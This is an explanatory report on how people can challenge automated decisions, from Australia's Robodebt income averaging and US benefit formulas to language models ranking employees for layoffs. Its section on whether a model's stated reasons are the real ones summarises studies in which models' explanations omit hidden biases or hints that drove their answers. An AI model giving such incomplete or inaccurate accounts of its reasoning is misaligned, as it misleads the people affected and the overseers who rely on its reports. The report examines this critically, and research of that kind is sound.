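Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used the simplest calculation of the three. People on income-tested benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the government set their payments accordingly. Robodebt checked those reports against annual income from the tax office. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. If the estimate did not match what the person had reported, the government asked for an explanation and demanded repayment if it did not get a sufficient one.

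Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman works full time for the first half of the tax year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then stops work to study, earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
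|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Averaged wages (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged wages | no claim | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$450 |

The government would ask her to repay 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, out of the A$6,500 she had received. She owes nothing.

The tax office's figure and the arithmetic in this example are correct, but the rule is wrong. The law made her benefit depend on what she earned in each fortnight, and averaging treats some of the wages she earned when she was not claiming as if she had earned them when she was. If she had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, the average would have matched her reports and produced no debt.

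Few people on benefits had earnings like that. An expert who analysed government data for the later public inquiry describes the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients who had any earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the tax year. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

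### From a question to a debt

A mismatch between a tax record and a benefit claim is reasonable to ask about. An investigation comes before a cut, and in the example above one payslip or a letter from the employer would end the investigation. Some of the people Robodebt contacted did owe money. About 202,000 members of the later class action got nothing from its first settlement because the government had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied, rather than from averages.

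Robodebt went wrong by raising debts against people because they did not reply or lacked a payslip. This "effectively shifted the onus" of proof onto benefit recipients, in the words of a report quoted by the legal magazine LSJ. Before Robodebt, staff had used averaging fairly rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement. The scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person contacted in 2016 might have needed records of a casual job from six years earlier. When people could not produce such records, the government took the debt out of their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

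Deanna Amato had worked full time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. She told the inquiry it was "really obvious" that the government had averaged her wages over the whole year. She could see the calculation and what was wrong with it, and the facts supported her, but it took a test case in the Federal Court in 2019 to make the government admit that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

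The government's own review tribunal had already rejected averaging in numerous cases, but each win removed only one person's debt, and the government kept using software to calculate other people's debts by averaging. In a layoff, too, an employee might get a wrong figure corrected while the employer keeps calculating everyone else's the same way.

### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found in its July 2023 report that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act.

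The Commission also traced how the rule went ahead even though people had noticed the problem, in an account quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that legislation would be needed. By March, the proposal going to Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and falsely stated that how the government assessed income would not change.

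That history suggests that simplicity alone is not enough to expose a rule's faults. The formula was easy to understand, and the lawyers who read it found the flaw before the scheme began. But ministers and officials could still leave the formula out of the document on which Cabinet based its decision. If the rule had been published, outsiders could at least have made the same objection in 2015.

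Two of the Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. In one, the Commission calls for a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation on the department's website, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Expert access matters most for a scheme like Robodebt, since people such as Amato could understand their own debts without help. In the other, the Commission suggests giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Commission also wanted important first-instance tribunal decisions to be published and the department to have a system for bringing them to its head's attention, so that one person's win could prompt officials to reconsider the rule.

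### What the government repaid

| Item | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted | at least A$1.763 billion | about 433,000 |
| Money recovered from them, with refunds promised in full | about A$751 million | about 381,000 |
| Class action settlement, 2021 | A$112 million, including legal costs | about 394,000 eligible |
| Second settlement, 2026 | A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs | about 125,000 registered |

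The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By June 2021 it had refunded A$707.9 million of the money it had recovered and had promised to refund the rest, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

The second settlement was much larger than the first, largely because the claimants had more evidence. When the court approved the first one, the judge found little in the material to show that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never received. The claimants could now allege that senior public servants had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government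 agreed to pay a further sum more than four times the first settlement, so the allegation was never tested at trial.

The court approved the second settlement on June 23, 2026. Based on the number of registered claimants in Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, the average is A$3,800 each before the litigation funder's commission. Eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or prove larger losses. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the demands made in the scheme's first year. The settlement also covers some relatives of people who died, if the demand contributed to the death and the relative suffered a psychiatric illness as a result.

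Idaho's claimants likewise made no progress until they had the spreadsheet. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, found the same pattern in 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system won or secured a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended. Those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart, who coded all the cases alone, warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court, and 11 cases is a very small sample. Lawyers may also fight harder for documents when they already think the claim is strong. The figures therefore don't show that giving every claimant the evidence would produce a success rate close to 93%.

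### Taking away the person who could say no

In each case, the agency had reduced the role of the people who could have caught its mistakes. Arkansas ended its nurses' discretion when it introduced the formula. Idaho eliminated the reconsideration step, in which staff had raised most of the budgets they reviewed. Under Robodebt, the agency cut back the human investigation that used to follow a mismatch.

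None of the formulas required this. Idaho could have kept both its spreadsheet and its reviewers, who would have continued to correct some budgets that were too low. Arkansas could have let nurses add hours to the formula's result and record why. That would have brought back some of the inconsistency that an objective tool was supposed to remove, but the department could have limited it by checking which nurses added hours most often.

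Simple calculations did help some claimants. K.C. could follow hers once she had it, and Amato found the flaw in hers without an expert. But K.C. also needed a way to prove an error in the assessor's booklet, and Amato needed an official who would drop the debt when she pointed out that she had been a student for half the year. The amputee's answer was already accurate, so only someone with permission to depart from the result could have helped.

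A language model given the whole file might well have caught some of these errors. It would probably treat a missing foot as relevant to how much help somebody needs, or detect that a student's wages stopped before the benefit began. A program could do the second check without a language model by comparing the two dates. For the first, an agency could use a model to pick out odd results and send them to a nurse.

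If the model set the hours itself, claimants would have less to challenge. Idaho's claimants found fixed amounts in those hidden cells, and their experts could trace each amount back to the records behind it. If a model read K.C.'s form and medical notes and proposed a budget of $30,000, there would be no separate figure for her age that she could dispute.

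## What a person needs to overturn a ranking

K.C. could object that her age should not have cost her $3,190.68, but the agency could reply that disliking a figure is no reason to change it. Freiesleben and colleagues formally define what would count as a reason. They treat contestability as the counterpart of recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better result next time. Recourse is meant for decisions that are assumed to be right, but a person who contests a decision believes it was wrong. A benefit claimant may be able to use recourse when applying again, but most laid-off employees will not get a second decision.

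### The correct, the warranted and the actual decision

Suppose a firm wants to keep the people who will meet their targets next year, so it keeps anyone with more than a 60% chance of doing so. The definitions distinguish three decisions about Brandt. In the formulas, 1 means "keep", 0 means "dismiss", and t is the cutoff of 0.6.

| Decision | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | d* = y | Keep Brandt if Brandt will in fact meet the targets (y = 1) |
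| Warranted by the true facts | d = 1 if p(x) > t, otherwise 0 | Keep Brandt if more than 60% of people with Brandt's true record, x, meet their targets |
| Actual | d′ = 1 if p′(x′) > t, otherwise 0 | Keep Brandt if the model's estimate, p′, for the record on file, x′, is above 60% |

Suppose 66% of people with Brandt's true record meet their targets, so the facts warrant keeping Brandt. But payroll has counted some absences twice, and the model gives the faulty record a score of 0.52, so the firm dismisses Brandt. Brandt can contest the dismissal because it differs from the decision the facts warrant. If Brandt would have missed the targets anyway because of an illness nobody could foresee, the dismissal was correct in hindsight, even though the facts did not support it.

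"Correct" here means only that the decision serves the firm's own aims, which may be bad. Freiesleben and colleagues see an advantage in this definition, because most disputes are negotiated out of court, and a firm committed to its aims should give way when somebody shows that its decision doesn't serve them. They concede that many real disputes are more hostile than that.

### Why explaining the model is not enough

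Nobody can observe next year's results today, so Brandt needs other evidence that the decision was wrong. Computer scientists have often suggested that explanations of the model could provide this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common kinds of explanation and prove that each can show only that the model made an error on some record similar to Brandt's.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the record that would have altered the result, such as one fewer day of absence. Brandt may reasonably think that one day shouldn't matter and that both records deserve the same decision. If that is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the error could be in the result for the altered record, in which case people with either record should be laid off.

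LIME, another method, scores many slightly altered copies of a person's record and fits a straight line to the results. If the line shows that extra training lowers the score, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some similar records. The error may still be too small to move anyone across the cutoff.

An anchor is a condition under which the model nearly always gives the same result for similar records. For example, if the anchor is more than ten days' absence, the model might select nearly all similar people who meet it for dismissal. Brandt may think a top rating is reason enough to keep someone. If Brandt is right, and enough similar records combine a top rating with more than ten days' absence, the model must be wrong to select at least one of those people.

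All three arguments also rely on the person's intuition, which can be mistaken. A lender can be right to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even though their records are almost identical. Since nearly every model makes errors somewhere, finding one in a case similar to Brandt's is only weak evidence about whether Brandt should have kept the job.

### Three grounds that can reverse a decision

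The simplest ground for overturning a ranking is a wrong input. If Brandt proves that payroll counted the absences twice, and the model would keep Brandt when given the corrected record, the firm can resist only by doubting its own model. To make this argument, Brandt has to see the file and find out what the model does with the corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "what-if" access for the ability to test a limited number of alternative records.

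Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give different answers about the same person. It arises because training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process. Suppose the firm trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and Brandt keeps the job under 30 of them. If the facts warrant keeping Brandt, 70 models are wrong, and if they warrant dismissal, 30 are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about Brandt. This assumes that the recorded facts are accurate and that the firm has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

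The same reasoning gives an awkward result when a firm has to lay off exactly one person. Say 45 of the 100 models pick Brandt, 40 pick Celik and 15 pick Adler. At least 55 models are wrong, whoever should go. That is a strong reason to distrust any one model's choice, but Brandt is still the most common choice. The disagreement would be a better argument for deciding by length of service than for dismissing Celik.

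The remaining ground is overruling evidence, a relevant fact that the model never considered. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a student accused of cheating produces earlier drafts of the essay. They prove that considering more evidence does not increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the decision-maker predicts as well as the evidence allows. People often don't predict that well. The experts in Kuncel's review could use extra information and still predicted less accurately than formulas. The proof supports letting Brandt mention the parent's operation, but a manager could ignore it or give it far too much weight.

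Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in Europe may already have a right to all this evidence under Article 22 of the GDPR and a related passage on correcting errors. That reading goes further than the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which gave the customer a right to an explanation but not a right to test the system herself.

### A narrower definition

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand the reversal of a decision. This definition covers only individual decisions, not whether a firm should use the model at all. For simplicity, Huang and Grote also assume that no human makes the final choice.

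However, they require less evidence. Information is enough if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, even if it would not settle the outcome. Brandt's corrected absence record would probably meet that standard before anyone reran the model.

Some counterfactual explanations are useful by this definition. If the model would have kept Dietz at age 35, with everything else unchanged, Dietz has evidence of age discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

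Getting the right explanation is difficult. An employer could truthfully tell Dietz that a higher rating would have been enough, without mentioning age. A model might also reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted only as a white man, so changing only her race or only her sex would not change the decision. Five yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 31 combinations. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own tests, with help from a caseworker. For clerical errors, they recommend the much simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether they are accurate.

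### Seniority, scores and language models compared

Neither paper applies its argument to choosing people for a layoff, so the comparison below is this report's own extension of the three grounds.

| Ground | Last in, first out | Fitted score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | A contract proves the date, and anyone can redo the order | The employee needs the file and a way to rerun the score | The employee needs the file and many reruns, because a false sentence may not have affected the result |
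| Predictive multiplicity | None, since everyone gets the same order from the same dates | The firm can train equally good models and count their answers | Other runs, prompts and models may disagree, but nobody has defined which count as equally good |
| Overruling evidence | The rule excludes it | The score has no place for it, so a person must weigh it | The firm can add it to the file, but nothing fixes how much it should count |

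The table suggests that someone ranked by a seniority rule can easily challenge the facts behind the ranking but can't use other evidence to overrule it. It also suggests that people can present more evidence against a language model's ranking, but have no fixed standard for showing that it is wrong.

A seniority rule excludes relevant evidence only when service stands in for something else, such as experience. If the firm's aim is to reward service itself, the newest employee is by definition the correct choice, so Adler's skill cannot show that dismissing Adler was a mistake. A published rule can also be one of several defensible ones. Two of the four German points schemes removed Brandt and two removed Celik, but that disagreement is about aims, not about whether anyone applied a scheme correctly.

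The claim about language models is more defensible. To show that a model was wrong about Brandt, someone has to define the outcome y, and the question "whom does the business need least?" does not define it. Without y, there is no true probability p(x) to compare with the model's answer. Brandt can show that a fact was false or that the answer changes between runs, but not that the model gave a true fact too much weight.

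An employer could supply part of the missing standard by fixing the criteria in advance and recording the evidence for each mark. But the more it does this, the closer the model comes to filling in a points scheme instead of reading the whole file freely.

### Five ways for a challenge to fail

A person with good grounds for overturning a ranking still needs evidence to prove them. In Stewart's survey of 168 disputes, claimants who obtained evidence won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, in general terms or not at all. Claimants who obtained no evidence nearly always failed, including in all four cases where they had received a detailed explanation.

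The way Stewart sorted the cases, as well as the selection of cases that reach court, may have widened the gap between the two groups. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable complaint and no access if their complaint stayed general, so claimants with a clear case were more likely to end up in the successful group. At least three of the failures without access were drivers' cases against Uber or Lyft that ended because of arbitration agreements, and better evidence might not have changed those outcomes. The number of failures without access is either 10 or 12, depending on which of Stewart's tables is used.

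Eight cases failed even with access to the evidence. Six of these were claims against online platforms, which a US law known as Section 230 shields from liability for much of what users post.

Stewart distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail, and several of the layoff and benefit cases fit them.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a reason | John Brown Engineering kept employees' marks secret |
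| There is a reason but no evidence to test it | Houston's teachers could not reproduce their scores |
| There is evidence but nowhere to take it | A platform records when it removed a post but offers no appeal |
| There is an appeal but no standard for winning it | Idaho's managers applied a "health and safety" test that nobody had defined |
| There is a standard but no remedy | Idaho's hearing officers could not change a budget |

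Most laws on automated decisions address the problem of employees not being given a reason. An employer can comply with these laws and still leave an employee unable to get past a later stage of challenging the ranking.

### Rerunning a system with changed inputs

Stewart proposes a right to rerun the system, so that people can get evidence without a lawsuit. Anyone who loses out could ask for access within 30 days and submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data. The organisation would have to use the version of the system that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person affected. This could be a problem for a manager who ranked staff with a commercial chatbot, because the vendor may since have replaced the model.

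A change that should be irrelevant would give grounds for an appeal if it did any of the following:

- reversed the result
- moved the person more than 15 percentile points
- moved a person near the cutoff more than 5 points
- formed part of a pattern of at least three changes consistent with known discrimination

The organisation would then have to justify the difference. Stewart says the thresholds are adjustable, and bases them partly on informal tests in which equivalent inputs produced scores that differed by 2 to 5 percentile points.

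Stewart illustrates the right with Maria, a hypothetical 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 when the cutoff is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, which would be strong evidence of age bias. Replacing "J2EE, SOAP" with "Spring Boot, REST" raises it to 0.69. This is weaker evidence because the technologies differ and the employer may need the newer ones. Stewart accepts that people will often dispute whether the original and changed versions are equivalent.

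The results are harder to interpret when a language model's answers vary between runs. If a model selects Brandt for layoff in 60% of runs, a single rerun would spare Brandt 40% of the time even if the change to the file had no effect. A model's explanations can also vary between runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) advises against treating any single run as definitive.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) deal with this by running each version of an input 30 times and comparing the rates. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two of its parameters. But if the model selects Brandt about half the time, a difference of less than roughly 25 percentage points between two sets of 30 runs could easily be chance.

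Comparing two versions this way takes 60 runs, which is more than Stewart's allowance. The limit would work better if it applied to the number of altered files and the employer had to run each one many times. This need not be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on a full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments, though a prompt with ten thick personnel files would cost more.

The employer should also shuffle the files between runs, because *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, that order affects a model's choice. Each run also needs a new conversation, because an earlier answer can influence the next one (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, 2025).

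Brandt's best test may be to rerun the file unchanged. If 40% of runs spare Brandt, the employer has no good reason to prefer the run it happened to act on. This resembles predictive multiplicity, except that the conflicting results come from one model rather than several. Reducing the randomness would make the model repeat its answer without making that answer better founded.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

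Employees would need fewer reruns if they could trust a model's explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not influence it. Omissions are probably worse for employees because they are unlikely to dispute a factor the explanation never mentions.

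*Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose a female candidate as a male one. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models can infer candidates' demographics from clues such as their college, and that the resulting bias does not show in their written reasoning.

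Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such omissions in seven models. They changed one attribute at a time and looked for attributes that shifted decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. In hiring, the hidden effects reached about 5 percentage points and mostly favoured women and Black candidates. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, its reasoning treated the same debts as insurmountable in one and acceptable in the other. These effects are small, and the models are no longer current, but a rejected applicant would have seen no sign of them.

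Sometimes the influence on a ranking appears only in text that the employee never sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 12 open models that write out their working before answering, and gave them misleading hints. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, the hint was acknowledged in the working but not in the answer. In 11.8%, it was acknowledged in neither. An employer that gives an employee the final explanation but not the working may therefore be withholding the most useful part.

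Unsound reasons are also common. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19% of the symptoms medical models cited drove their answers. For anatomical findings, the figure was 32%.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between encyclopedia entries and name something that a rejected entry lacked. About 32% of the specific objections were false, because the entry contained the supposedly missing fact. An employee could catch that kind of error by pointing to the fact on the page. In some tests but not others, adding a fact that really was missing changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did.

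The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on seven kinds of question, including whether an employee was likely to leave a company soon. Other models then had to predict how each model would answer a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

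(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the new case wrong. An explanation can help Brandt decide what to test first, but it isn't proof of what happened.

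A true explanation can still mislead someone about what they need to change. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain decisions made by fixed rules, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. One family was disqualified from public housing both for having over $100,000 in assets and for owning a suitable home. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family got its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be rejected again because of the home.

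The same thing could happen to a family contesting the decision. It might prove that the agency had overstated its assets, and only then learn about the other rule. Among explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% left out something the applicant would also have had to change. The leading commercial models did much better, giving people enough information to change the result in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons. But an agency that uses fixed rules does not need a language model to find the reasons, because its program can list every rule the applicant failed.

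### Whether a decision feels fair

People seem to value explanations whether or not they can check them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes earlier research in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear reasons specific to their case. This was true of both human and automated decisions, and the reasons considerably narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between them. A human reviewer or a right of appeal might affect people differently than explanations do.

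*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that people judge fairness mainly against their own understanding of how a system works. If that is right, an employee who wrongly believes a model ignores sick leave might accept a ranking they would otherwise fight. A fluent but incomplete explanation could have the same effect. If an employer receives few complaints after explaining its layoffs, the reason may therefore be a persuasive explanation rather than good choices.

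### Comparison with colleagues and their privacy

In a layoff, the cutoff t depends on how everyone else in the pool scores, so Brandt might prove that an error lowered the score by two points and still lose the job because Celik is three points ahead. Stewart says access to evidence lets people, among other things, compare their case with similar ones, but the proposed testing system would not reveal other people's information. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a person could reasonably be compared with the most similar real people who got a different result, but that showing those people's records raises privacy concerns.

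How much privacy colleagues lose depends on the method. Last in, first out exposes only starting dates, while the German points schemes also use age, family and disability. A language model may have read sick notes, complaints and private emails, and Brandt could need all of them to understand why Celik ranked higher. The judges in *British Aerospace v Green* refused access to colleagues' forms even though the forms contained far less personal information.

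Withholding the files does not fully protect colleagues if people can rerun the ranking. Suppose Brandt is ranked under the 1988 German scheme and can enter different lengths of service to see the resulting rank. Brandt moves into first place once Brandt's total passes 75, so Dietz must have 75 points. If Brandt knows Dietz's age and starting date, which account for 70 points, 5 are left. Children earn 4 points each and marriage earns 8, so only a severe disability can explain the 5. Brandt could learn this in about seven well-chosen tests, far fewer than the 50 that Stewart would allow.

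Huang and Grote accept that privacy requires a limit on the number of tests, although each test improves a person's chance of finding an error. In a small pool, even a strict limit may not protect privacy. An employer could instead let an independent person see every file, run the tests Brandt asks for, and report only whether the order around the cutoff was right. Stewart suggests licensed representatives of this kind for sensitive areas such as fraud detection. Brandt would have to trust the representative's word, but the representative could check both sides of the comparison.

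A checker can review a points scheme's ranking from a list of numbers with the names removed, but to review a language model's ranking, the checker has to read the same file the model used, including Celik's sick notes.
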